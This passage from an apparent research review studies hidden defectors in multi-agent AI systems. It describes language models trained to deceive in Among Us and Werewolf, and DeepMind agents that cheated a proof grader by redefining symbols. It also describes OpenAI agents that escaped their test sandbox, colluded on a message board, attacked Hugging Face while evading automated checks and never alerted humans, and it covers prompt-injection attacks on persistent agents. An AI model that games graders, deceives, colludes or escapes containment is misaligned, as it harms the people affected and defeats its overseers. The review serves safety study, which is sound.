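In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim loses 2. Suppose an agent gives weight w to its partner's payoff and 1 − w to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 4 − 6w, so an agent that considers only the current round should cooperate if w is above one third. The threshold is the same if the partner defects. Under Baker's rules for drawing the weights, about three in eight agents in a two-player game are above it. An agent therefore meets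 both willing cooperators and defectors during training, and often has to watch a partner to find out which kind it is.

Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, with accurate information and no shared rewards. Agents trained only on their own payoffs always defected. Those trained with uncertain preferences mostly cooperated with each other but retaliated against a program that always defected. In a three-player version, where two agents played while the third watched, only agents trained with uncertainty learned to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others. Their memory for reputations was far from perfect, though it improved when they sometimes trained against older versions of themselves.

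The same training also taught agents to form coalitions, which sometimes harmed the agents left out. In a survival game with enough food for two of the three agents, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths. All three had the same goal, so an agent that a group learns to exclude is not necessarily a defector.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that cooperated without sharing any rewards. The agents were small neural networks, much simpler than language models, trained on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with randomly chosen rules. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out during the game and adapt.

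Their ability to adapt made them exploitable. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained another against it, the second agent learned to steer the first into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two agents that had both learned to do this played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became cooperative. Agents that trained only against another learning agent, or that received information identifying their partner, ended up defecting against each other.

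Knowing a partner's type destroyed cooperation here, although it did no harm in the experiments by Li and colleagues. This difference fits the theory of small groups, in which doubt can keep selfish players cooperating when they would otherwise defect, but does not help a team that already wants to cooperate. A hidden defector could also exploit the behavior that Weis and colleagues found, because an agent that adjusts quickly to its partner can be led by one that understands how it adjusts.

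### Language models that learn to accuse and to mislead

Language models in hidden-role games have to use conversation as evidence. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to play as one of four Crewmates against one Impostor in Among Us. Rewarding it only for winning and completing tasks did not teach it to find the Impostor. Even a model that could already find the Impostor soon went back to voting at random, because one vote rarely decides a game and a player who votes carelessly can still win.

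The researchers therefore added two more specific training signals. They trained the listeners to name the true Impostor after each message, and they rewarded the speaker if its message had made the other Crewmates more confident in the right answer. The Crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and their win rate settled between 51% and 56% against Impostors trained to beat them.

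Both sides learned to deceive during training. Impostors copied the way Crewmates talked and answered accusations by accusing others, and Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes supported the Impostors. Crewmates made up evidence against the real Impostor, since they were rewarded for persuading others whether or not their messages were true. A team trained like this may become better at finding traitors while its members' statements become less reliable evidence.

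Zhang and colleagues, who trained models to infer hidden roles more accurately, also trained models to deceive. In One Night Werewolf, they rewarded the Minion, a player who secretly helps the Werewolf, for turning votes against an innocent player. The Werewolf team's win rate rose by 48% with DeepSeek-7B and by 16.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 4% to 6% with three other models. Gains in inference were more even across models, which suggests that models may learn to recognise deception more reliably than they learn to deceive. However, the preprint is unfinished, and one of its inference curves is labelled a placeholder.

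The two abilities can also develop together. In Avalon, the Assassin is on the evil side and can win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player. The trained Assassin, rewarded only for winning, learned to make short, agreeable comments throughout the game and then name Merlin. The other players would have found it hard to tell these comments from quiet cooperation.

Persuasion without good inference can hurt an honest team, because a persuasive agent that suspects the wrong player may spread a false accusation. In a separate test without any training, Zhang and colleagues gave different instructions to models on the good side in Werewolf. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games without an instruction to plan how to influence others, 12% with it, and 34% when also told to keep track of who might be a Werewolf.

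### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar traitors

Zhang and colleagues tested one trained team in 100 games against each of nine other models playing the Werewolves. The team's win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. The researchers report no win rate for an untrained team against these models, so some of this success may be due to weak Werewolves. But the team won only about 10% of nine-player games at the start of training, so training probably accounts for a large part of the gain.

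Only the enemies were unfamiliar, though. The same trained model controlled every good-side player, so none of them had to decide whether to trust an honest stranger. They also identified the Werewolves only modestly well, scoring 0.52 to 0.64 where 1 is perfect. They may have won partly because copies of one model vote together easily.

Sarkar and colleagues found that such teamwork can transfer badly to new partners. When they trained all the Crewmates together, the Crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This won nearly every game at first, because only the Impostor talked. But an honest newcomer that reported what it had seen would have been voted out first. The researchers prevented this by keeping one Crewmate from learning, so the others had to work with a partner that did not share their habits.

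Traitors that behave differently from those in training are a harder problem. Suppose honest agents defect by mistake in 5% of rounds and the training traitors defect in half of them. If an agent trained this way starts with a 10% estimate that another agent is a traitor, it will lower that estimate to about 0.02% after ten cooperative rounds. But if the real traitors always cooperate for the first ten rounds and then defect, the estimate should instead rise to 16%, because they are slightly more likely than honest agents to have a perfect record.

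The number of traitors in training also matters. If half the training partners were traitors but only 1% of real partners are, an agent that is 90% sure it has found one should be only about 8% sure. Under the 20% limit from the loading-plan example, it would abandon a partner that is very probably honest. Crewmates that have always played with exactly one Impostor may misjudge their partners even more, because they have never trained on a team without one.

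The experiments cover only a narrow range of traitors. Li and colleagues allowed one traitor, which stayed a traitor for the whole episode. Baker's main experiments included selfish agents but none that aimed to harm others, and the programs in the study by Weis and colleagues followed fixed rules and had no aim. A more demanding test would leave one class of traitors out of training, such as those that wait before they defect, and then measure the damage they do and how often agents abandon honest partners.

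Training on real cases would not easily fill the gap. Li and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues could train their agents because the simulation recorded who the traitor was. Better-labelled examples may help with familiar tricks. *AVCORP* (2026), for example, pairs statements from deception games with labels for the tactic used and reasoning about what the players believe. But a company's own records would identify only the defectors it had caught. They would list the others as honest, so agents trained on those records would learn to trust the behaviour that had escaped detection.

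## Observed agent populations and incidents

When researchers plant a traitor, they decide in advance who will defect and how. Real groups of a hundred or more agents have also misbehaved without anyone planning it, sometimes over days or weeks. Records of these cases show whether betrayal and distrust arise on their own and how they develop. The records rarely include a comparison group in which nobody defected, so W₀ (the result without a defector) and W₁ (the result with a defector but everyone else's behaviour unchanged) are usually unknown. Observers also have to infer the agents' types from behaviour, so they count a defector that did nothing suspicious as honest.

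### A hundred mathematicians and a faulty grader

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of a group of agents that began to cheat. The researchers had only wanted to see how 100 agents would collaborate on 71 mathematical conjectures, according to The Next Web (*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the news site tbreak reports that they had the same core instructions and differed only in their assigned mathematical personas. Under the instructions, agents had to produce genuine proofs and would get no credit if they tried to bypass the checks.

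The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the grader. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture without changing the text, and the grader would accept the result. This was like proving that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes after redefining "prime" to mean any positive whole number. Other agents found the fake proofs while browsing the library for good techniques and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems, an average of one every 48 seconds.

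Of the 100 agents, nine cheated without hesitation, five refused at first and then joined in, and 24 refused and protested. The other 62 never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 63% opposed it.

Any agent could detect the cheating by opening a fake proof in the library and seeing what its author had done, so the case mainly shows how honest agents respond to defection they have detected. This openness could protect the group only if some agent checked the proofs in time, but most were busy with their own and didn't look before the problems ran out.

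The agents that did notice the cheating could do little about it, because they could not remove a fake proof or penalise its author. One told three others that they had been swindled, and announced in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored order. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. The warning, which Clark quotes, said that cheaters had already "solved" every problem, so the group lost almost nothing when the agent left. Several agents sent complaints and proposed repairs through a feedback channel, but nobody was monitoring it during the run.

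The five agents that changed sides did a different kind of harm from agents that withdrew to protect themselves. One saw the grader accept fakes and decided that the threat of no credit was a bluff. Another tried to compete honestly, but gave up after cheaters repeatedly took the problems it was working on. This resembles a fishery in which one agent's overfishing leads others to take more. The five made up 17% of the 29 agents that knew about the trick and initially refused to use it. That share might have been higher if the problems had lasted longer.

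It is unclear how much harm the cheating did, because some of the conjectures were open questions that the agents might never have solved honestly, and there was no comparison run with a sound grader. The same division into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs, so it was not due to chance, but it may be specific to this model and this competition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

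In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

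Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among these. Most agents had got the answers by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check, so the attack gained them nothing.

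Few agents objected to the attack. Of the 533 agents on the message board around the time it started, more than 90% soon joined it. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another that continued but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says that OpenAI's report also describes some well-behaved agents, so there may have been other cases of restraint. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought that this wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

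One refusal was a poor guide to an agent's other conduct, as it had been in the hunt for Easter eggs. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the login details used in the attack.

| | DeepMind agents | OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that could see the misconduct | 38 | 533 on the board around the start of the attack |
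| Share that took part | 37% | More than 90% |
| Complaints meant for humans | Several | None found |
| Who benefited from a successful trick | Whoever submitted first | Potentially every agent with an impossible task |
| Channel for complaints | Provided, but unmonitored | None that the agents could see |

This comparison can't establish that open communication produces whistleblowers and secret communication produces accomplices, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. A DeepMind agent that cheated took a problem away from the others, which gave them a reason to complain, while an OpenAI agent that found a way to fool the grader would have helped its peers. The two groups also used different models.

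The OpenAI agents on the board were also not a random sample. Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The test involved tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, just 6% used the board. The agents most likely to object may never have seen it.

### Trust among the attackers

The agents on the board trusted each other readily, even though they were strangers with different tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. When one tried to delay such an experiment, another urged it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of agents. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

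After one agent admitted on July 13 that it had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. METR counted at least 19 agents that published signing keys and 429 signed messages that day. This protection took little effort and let cooperation continue. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and even a valid signature doesn't show what the sender wants.

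These agents were not hard to detect. They left thousands of readable messages on OpenAI's own servers, and METR found that they rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although they often tried to evade automated checks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first note from one agent to others appeared on May 12. On June 27, staff investigating an alert traced suspicious activity to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after another alert on July 19, 68 days after the first note. The people responsible for responding had not understood what the earlier warning signs meant. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test, and says that the ones it uses in its products would have flagged the behaviour.

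METR's finding that no agent alerted a human is less certain than its count of messages. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. METR warns that these copies often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and it can't rule out that they were deliberately deceptive. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the grader. The falsifications METR found were all small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

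### When agents turn together

The OpenAI agents don't fit the definition of a hidden defector well. Nobody had given them a harmful objective, and they seem to have turned to the attack because their tasks were impossible and other agents offered a way out. They deceived the systems that were supposed to contain them but mostly cooperated with each other. An agent that secretly reported the attack would have helped protect OpenAI and Hugging Face, but it would have been a hidden defector from the attackers' point of view.

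When agents are copies of the same model, asking what would make them misbehave is more useful than asking whether a particular one is a traitor. They may all have the same tendencies, which show only in certain situations. Long records of good behaviour then provide little reassurance if none includes such a situation.

Suppose a group contains 100 copies of a model, and each has a 1% chance of defecting in a given week. In the first column of the table, the copies defect independently, while in the second they either all defect or all stay honest. Both columns average one defector a week.

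| Group fails if it contains | Chance of failure if independent | Chance of failure if together |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 defector | 63% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| At least 20 | Practically zero | 1% |

As in the Stag Hunt, correlation between copies helps a fragile group, but it removes the benefit of designing a group to tolerate some defectors. A group that can tolerate 19 defectors is almost perfectly safe if copies defect independently, but no safer than a fragile group if they defect together. Once one copy defects, there may also be no honest copies left to report it.

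Copies of the same model don't always make the same choice. More than 90% of the OpenAI agents on the board joined the attack, but only 14 of the 38 DeepMind agents that knew about the trick used it, although all 38 were copies of the same model. Being copies probably matters more when the agents also face the same incentives.

Anderson describes two ways many agents could defect at once. Harmful ideas may spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment may affect them all. The July attack probably involved both. METR had an AI agent classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 25 as having accepted an assignment or a share of the work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications closely.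 Taken at face value, they suggest that most agents joined because they had the same problem, and that peer influence also contributed. The agents then learned from the board what to attack and how.

Agents also invented message boards more than once. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it unknowingly deleted an earlier board, but agents had created another by July 8. The founder of the main July board didn't know that others had started a different one a few hours before. Clark also reports that in mid-June, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. These agents may have shared a habit without having agreed on a plan. OpenAI says that the research model behind most of the attack trained while the earlier board was in use, and that unauthorised communication became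 more common during one of the training runs that contributed to it.

An experiment could separate the effects of impossible tasks and a board by giving some agents impossible tasks without a board, and others a board with solvable tasks. If agents misbehaved only when they had both, removing either would help. Anderson cites one study that found the spread of harmful ideas is currently easy to prevent, but such experiments may not reproduce the ideas that would spread in practice.

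He considers these sudden turns less dangerous than a conspiracy of agents waiting for a signal, but harder to rule out with existing tests. An audit that looks for a consistent hidden goal could pass every agent, because the agents don't have one until the situation arises. He therefore recommends monitoring a group with a different model, ideally from another developer. The DeepMind case suggests that copies can sometimes police each other, but operators can't rely on this.

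### Agents living with attackers and scams

Misconduct in the DeepMind and OpenAI groups developed within hours or days. Studies of longer-running agents can show whether suspicion lasts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a live chat server for two weeks and gave them their own email accounts, lasting memories and full control of a computer's command line. Twenty researchers talked to the agents. Some made ordinary requests, while others posed as an agent's owner or slipped in malicious instructions. The paper's eleven case studies include agents obeying people other than their owners and disclosing sensitive information.

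Shapira and colleagues count ten vulnerabilities and six instances of safe behaviour. These figures don't show how often an attack succeeds, because the researchers were looking for failures and could keep trying until they found one. The agents' instructions also told them to help any researcher who asked, which limited how distrustful they could be. The study therefore shows that hidden attackers can take over agents in a realistic setting, but not how agents would balance caution against cooperation with each other.

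In another experiment, agents recognised danger and still failed to protect themselves. Techno-Science reports that researchers created eight simulated worlds with ten agents each and ran them for 16 days. They hid malicious instructions in content that agents would read, spread false information, and exposed agents' private memories to others. No world resisted all three attacks. Eight worlds are too few to prove that resistance is very rare, because even if 31% of such worlds could resist, there would be a 5% chance of finding none among eight.

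Some agents understood that the malicious content was dangerous and warned their neighbours, but sometimes kept interacting with it themselves. Some also stored the harmful instructions in memory. In one case, agents returned to a malicious address about 46 hours after the attack, so a check after one day would have missed it. The agents may have remembered the address but not the reason to avoid it. If so, storing a warning with the address might have helped, but a better detector wouldn't have. The researchers recommend separating agents' memories and tools more strictly and running longer safety tests.

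False information spread partly because agents were too trusting. In every world where this attack worked, some agents acted on false claims or published them before checking them. An honest agent that repeats a false claim can also look like a second, independent source.

Agents can also become more careful with experience without withdrawing from everyone. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that ran on their own budgets and had to keep themselves going. After bad experiences, they began to record how far they trusted each contact, and to check what others had done rather than rely on what they claimed. When one agent exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the community flagged it so that others didn't have to discover the fraud themselves.

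The same community developed a test of whether an agent was a genuine, continuing member. The agent had to pass an authentication check, show a record of paying its own way, and collect signatures from established agents. An honest newcomer with no contacts would find it difficult to collect signatures, while a group of defectors could sign for each other once one of them had become established. These are selected episodes, so they can't be used to estimate how many honest newcomers such a test would exclude or how many defectors it would stop.

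### How common are hidden defectors?

Nobody knows how often hidden defectors occur among deployed agents. Counting published incidents doesn't give the rate, because some come from tests with reduced safeguards and companies may not disclose every case. ITPro reports that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led to similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta. The German wiki incident became public because outside researchers found it, and OpenAI later said it was still deciding when and how to share such incidents.

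Random audits would provide better evidence, but they would have to be large. If auditors examined 1,000 randomly chosen agents with a perfect test and found no defectors, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300 in a population of 100,000. If the test detected only three defectors in ten, the rate could be as high as 1%. Both figures hold only if agents defect independently. An audit of 1,000 copies of one model in ordinary conditions might show nothing about what they would do when given an impossible task.

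A company could estimate how many defectors it misses by planting some of its own. If its monitors caught 20 of 50 planted defectors, their detection rate would be 40%. If they also caught six real defectors, the best estimate would be 15 real ones in total, with nine still undetected. The estimate would be too low if real defectors were better at hiding than the planted ones.

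## Trials of reputation, contracts, sanctions and identity checks

A group can protect itself from hidden defectors without knowing how many it has. Ratings and disclosure change what agents know about each other, while contracts and fines change what agents gain by defecting. Spending limits, or a go-between that acts on the agents' behalf, limit the damage a defector can do. Contracts and fines may deter a selfish supplier but not a saboteur whose owner is willing to pay for the harm. Limits on damage work against both, but they also restrict honest agents.

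### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games that tempt players to defect. In the traveler's dilemma, each of two players gains by undercutting the other's price. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can keep the proceeds. In a three-player public goods game, a contribution helps the group but returns less to the contributor than they put in. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

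In the plain games, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners each round and see their recent records. In a fuller version, they also see the records of their partners' earlier partners.
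- Mediator: a player can let a program move for it. The program's rules are public and can depend on who else has delegated.
- Contract: players agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

For the last two, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents voted on which to use. The table shows what share of the gain from full cooperation the agents obtained. The right-hand column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to the best-scoring models.

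| Mechanism | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The margins of error are 14 points for repetition, 8 for mediators and 4 for contracts, so the order of these three is uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences come from how well the models used them.

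Contracts probably did well because they can make a partner's intentions irrelevant. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector give its victim 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the partner does, so an agent that understands the contract doesn't need to guess its partner's type. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because agents usually voted for it and then accepted it.

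A mediator can also keep players that delegate to it from being exploited. It cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player that delegates alone. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest, which helps explain why contracts did better at first. Once users had moved away from the weaker models, the two mechanisms did equally well.

Repetition lost much of its effect when partners changed. An agent then had to judge from a stranger's record how that stranger would treat it, and trust that later partners would reward it for cooperating. Under the reputation mechanisms, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended. Models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so later partners saw records of defection. Agents cooperated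 less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This may be partly because agents lack records only at the start, before cooperation declines.

### What changes if one player is a saboteur

CoopEval did not include hidden harmful agents, so it shows whether a mechanism can make selfish agents cooperate, but not whether the mechanism protects them from an agent that tries to make the group fail. The right-hand column is especially optimistic here, because a saboteur's operator would not replace the saboteur for scoring badly. Tewolde and colleagues note that a few uncooperative agents could be enough to "poison the well" when partners keep changing.

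The contract in the example would still protect a saboteur's partner. If the saboteur defects, it earns 1 and its partner earns 2, so the saboteur bears the whole loss. But this works only if others can see the defection and the saboteur can pay. A contract would not help the carrier whose prices the supplier's agent secretly leaked, because nothing would trigger the payment.

A saboteur could also write a deliberate loophole into a contract, and it would be hard to distinguish from poor drafting. In the trust game, all the models except Claude proposed contracts that made cooperation a stable outcome only 50% to 67% of the time.

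Mediators can themselves cause withdrawal. Three contributors in the public goods game earn 1.5 each. If one holds back, it earns 2 and the others earn 1 each. A mediator that contributes only if all three delegate would then withhold the other two contributions, leaving everyone with 1. The group's total falls from 4.5 to 4 through direct damage, then to 3 through induced withdrawal. The agents that delegated earn 1 either way, so the withdrawal lowers only the payoff of the one that refused, from 2 to 1. A selfish agent would therefore delegate, but a saboteur might still refuse.

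### Ratings, slander and exclusion

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service where agents can look up other agents and tools before using them, then rate them from 0 to 1 afterwards. Newcomers start with a score of 0.5. A single rating has little effect, so one rating of 0 lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days.

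The researchers tested this scoring method in simulations of agents that followed fixed rules. Some agents always gave wrong answers, others behaved well before turning bad, and slanderers rated everyone 0. The slanderers caused almost no false accusations while they were clearly in the minority, but as they approached half the population, the system began to accuse nearly every honest agent.

Suppose honest raters give an honest agent 1 and slanderers give it 0. If 40% of raters are slanderers, its average rating is 0.6, and if 60% are, it is 0.4. A rule that accuses anyone scoring below 0.5 therefore clears every honest agent in the first case and accuses every one in the second. More ratings don't help if they come from the same mixture of raters. Colluding groups that praised their own members and condemned everyone else were also detectable only while they were in the minority.

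How well the system identified liars also depended on how agents used the scores. The table gives the system's F1 for three ways of choosing partners. F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and a perfect F1 is 1.

| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the score was higher | 0.94 |
| Only if the score and the amount of evidence were high enough | 0.07 |

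Under the strict rule, agents stopped using low-rated partners and so collected no new evidence against those partners. The rule is therefore a poor way to identify liars, but it may still have limited the harm they did, because agents that nobody uses can't give wrong answers. Counting the wrong answers agents received would be a better test of how well the rule protected them.

The strict rule also harms honest agents. With the simulation's settings, an agent needs recent ratings with a total weight of at least 1.25 to qualify. An honest agent that has just received two perfect ratings falls below this limit if nobody uses it for a little over two days. Newcomers without ratings don't qualify. Sending a small share of low-risk work to unrated agents would let them build a record.

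Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The ratings barely correlated with the site's own popularity scores. The lowest-rated agents mostly wrote lazy or self-promoting comments, and few attacked anyone. Low ratings may therefore identify careless agents much more often than hidden defectors, and a competent saboteur could earn high ratings.

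Other designs try to limit manipulation. *MiniRep* (2026) studies groups of language models that debate a question while malicious members try to steer them to a wrong answer. Its method limits the influence of agents that share an underlying model. It can also reduce an agent's influence on the basis of current evidence, even if the agent has an excellent record, which could help against a defector that cooperates at first and defects later. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a more decentralised system, in which each agent keeps its own opinions of others and a view of how they see it, and the connections between agents change over time.

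*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes that dishonest raters lose a deposit, some of their reputation, and access to future groups. Applying these penalties requires knowing which ratings are dishonest. If the system punished disagreement with the majority, a majority of slanderers could get honest raters fined and expelled.

### Punishment by peers

Unlike the DeepMind agents that protested against cheating, the agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) could punish others. The researchers assigned each agent a strategy, and some strategies called for punishing both defectors and agents that failed to punish. Defectors took over by the second round of evolution when the language model set the size of the penalties, but all the agents switched to a single cooperative strategy when the researchers set high penalties themselves.

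These agents identified whom to punish with very high accuracy. Hidden defectors would make this much harder, and mistakes can make punishment do more harm than good. Suppose cooperation earns 3 a round and cheating a cooperator earns 5, as in the first section's prisoner's dilemma. If agents punish 90% of defections and 5% of cooperative moves, a penalty just above 2.35 deters cheating, and an honest agent loses about 0.12 a round to false accusations. If they punish 30% of defections and 20% of cooperative moves, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter cheating. Honest agents then lose more than 4 a round, which is more than they earn from cooperating, so they would do better to leave.

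Agents may also punish the wrong behaviour. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in a public goods game could pay to penalise others after seeing each other's contributions. Adding punishment did not have the same effect as in human experiments. A model with 32 billion parameters penalised low contributors, but the targets varied across model sizes with no clear trend. Calling the penalty a "punishment" instead of a neutral "deduction" didn't reduce contributions, and for some models it produced the highest contributions of the four wordings tested.

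Punishing others also uses up an agent's own resources, and the theorem on large populations suggests that agents will be tempted to leave it to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language models choose in each round between a group whose members could spend a token to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Reasoning models tended to become free riders. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests testing an agent's willingness to sanction others as a separate property, which could show whether a group has enough members who would enforce its rules.

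### Why free names are costly

Exclusion and bad ratings have little effect on an agent that can come back under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much a group loses as a result. In its model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take a new name for free.

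If players can't change names, they can defect against anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. This fails if players can change names, because a cheat can take its gain and return as a newcomer. The group could respond to any cheating by defecting against everybody, but this would be as fragile as the contagion strategy described earlier.

The alternative is to make newcomers pay. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of leaving after each round, so players stay for ten rounds on average, and the population is very large. Established players defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it:

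1. A player that cheats an established partner gains 1, because it earns 2 instead of 1.
2. If it returns under a new name, it earns about 1.11 less in the next round than it would have under its old one. It has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so the expected loss is 1, which cancels the gain.
3. An honest newcomer pays the same price. It earns slightly less than nothing in its first round, instead of the 1 it would earn if others trusted it.

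Established players receive part of what newcomers lose, so the group loses only about 5% of the gains from cooperation. If a share α of players leaves each round, the loss is α/(2 − α), which is 14% if players stay for four rounds on average and 0.5% if they stay for 100. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Letting newcomers start with small stakes, as in the theory of small groups, is less efficient here because it wastes gains that established players could have received.

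AI agents may fit this model better than people do, because an operator can restart an agent under a new name in seconds. Agents created for a single short task would also be newcomers much of the time, so distrusting newcomers would do more harm. An operator could also run 100 copies of an agent, let them all pay their dues, and then have them all cheat together. If ratings follow the AI model instead of the individual copy, one bad copy would damage the reputation of the honest ones. Dues set to offset a gain of 1 won't stop an agent that expects to gain 50 from one betrayal, or a saboteur that accepts the loss.

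An entry fee could replace the bad treatment of newcomers, but it has to be high enough to deter the richest cheat. Suppose a wealthy operator values money one hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee must then exceed 100 to outweigh the wealthy operator's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor operator's agent could earn at most about 10 over its ten rounds, so it would never join.

On theoretical grounds, Friedman and Resnick favor giving each person one permanent name per community. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The community can then judge the person by their record without knowing who they are. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to limit names per operator, since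 an operator could get around a limit per agent by creating more agents.

### Revealing a secret only to those who reciprocate

An honest agent might also prove its honesty directly, but the proof could expose secrets that others can exploit. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show how conditional disclosure could solve this problem, using an adapted example in which two countries dispute a territory.

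Countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. A knows that B would win 80% of the time if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is strong. A weak B would accept 0.3 of the territory, but a strong B would accept no less than 0.7. A earns 0.58 on average by offering 0.3 and only 0.3 by offering 0.7, so it makes the lower offer, and a strong B goes to war. If a strong B could prove its strength, both countries would prefer any split that gives B between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. But B refuses the inspection that would prove it, because the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences that A could attack.

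In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that determines what that side reveals and does, depending on the other side's program. B's program would allow the inspection only if A's program guaranteed that A would accept a fair split and not exploit the weak point. If any player deviates, the others punish that player and share information only among themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players can then reach any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it.

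The proof relies on strong verification. A player can reveal or withhold its type, but can't claim a false one. The other players must also be sure that the program they inspected controls what the player does. The researchers suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's code and report only the agreed decisions. If a copy tries to send out other information that another agent's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

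DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems can't do this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code, and that different systems may be incompatible. Inspection can also create risks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that language-model agents that could read each other's programs both cooperated and deceived, and that being able to simulate another agent can make new threats possible.

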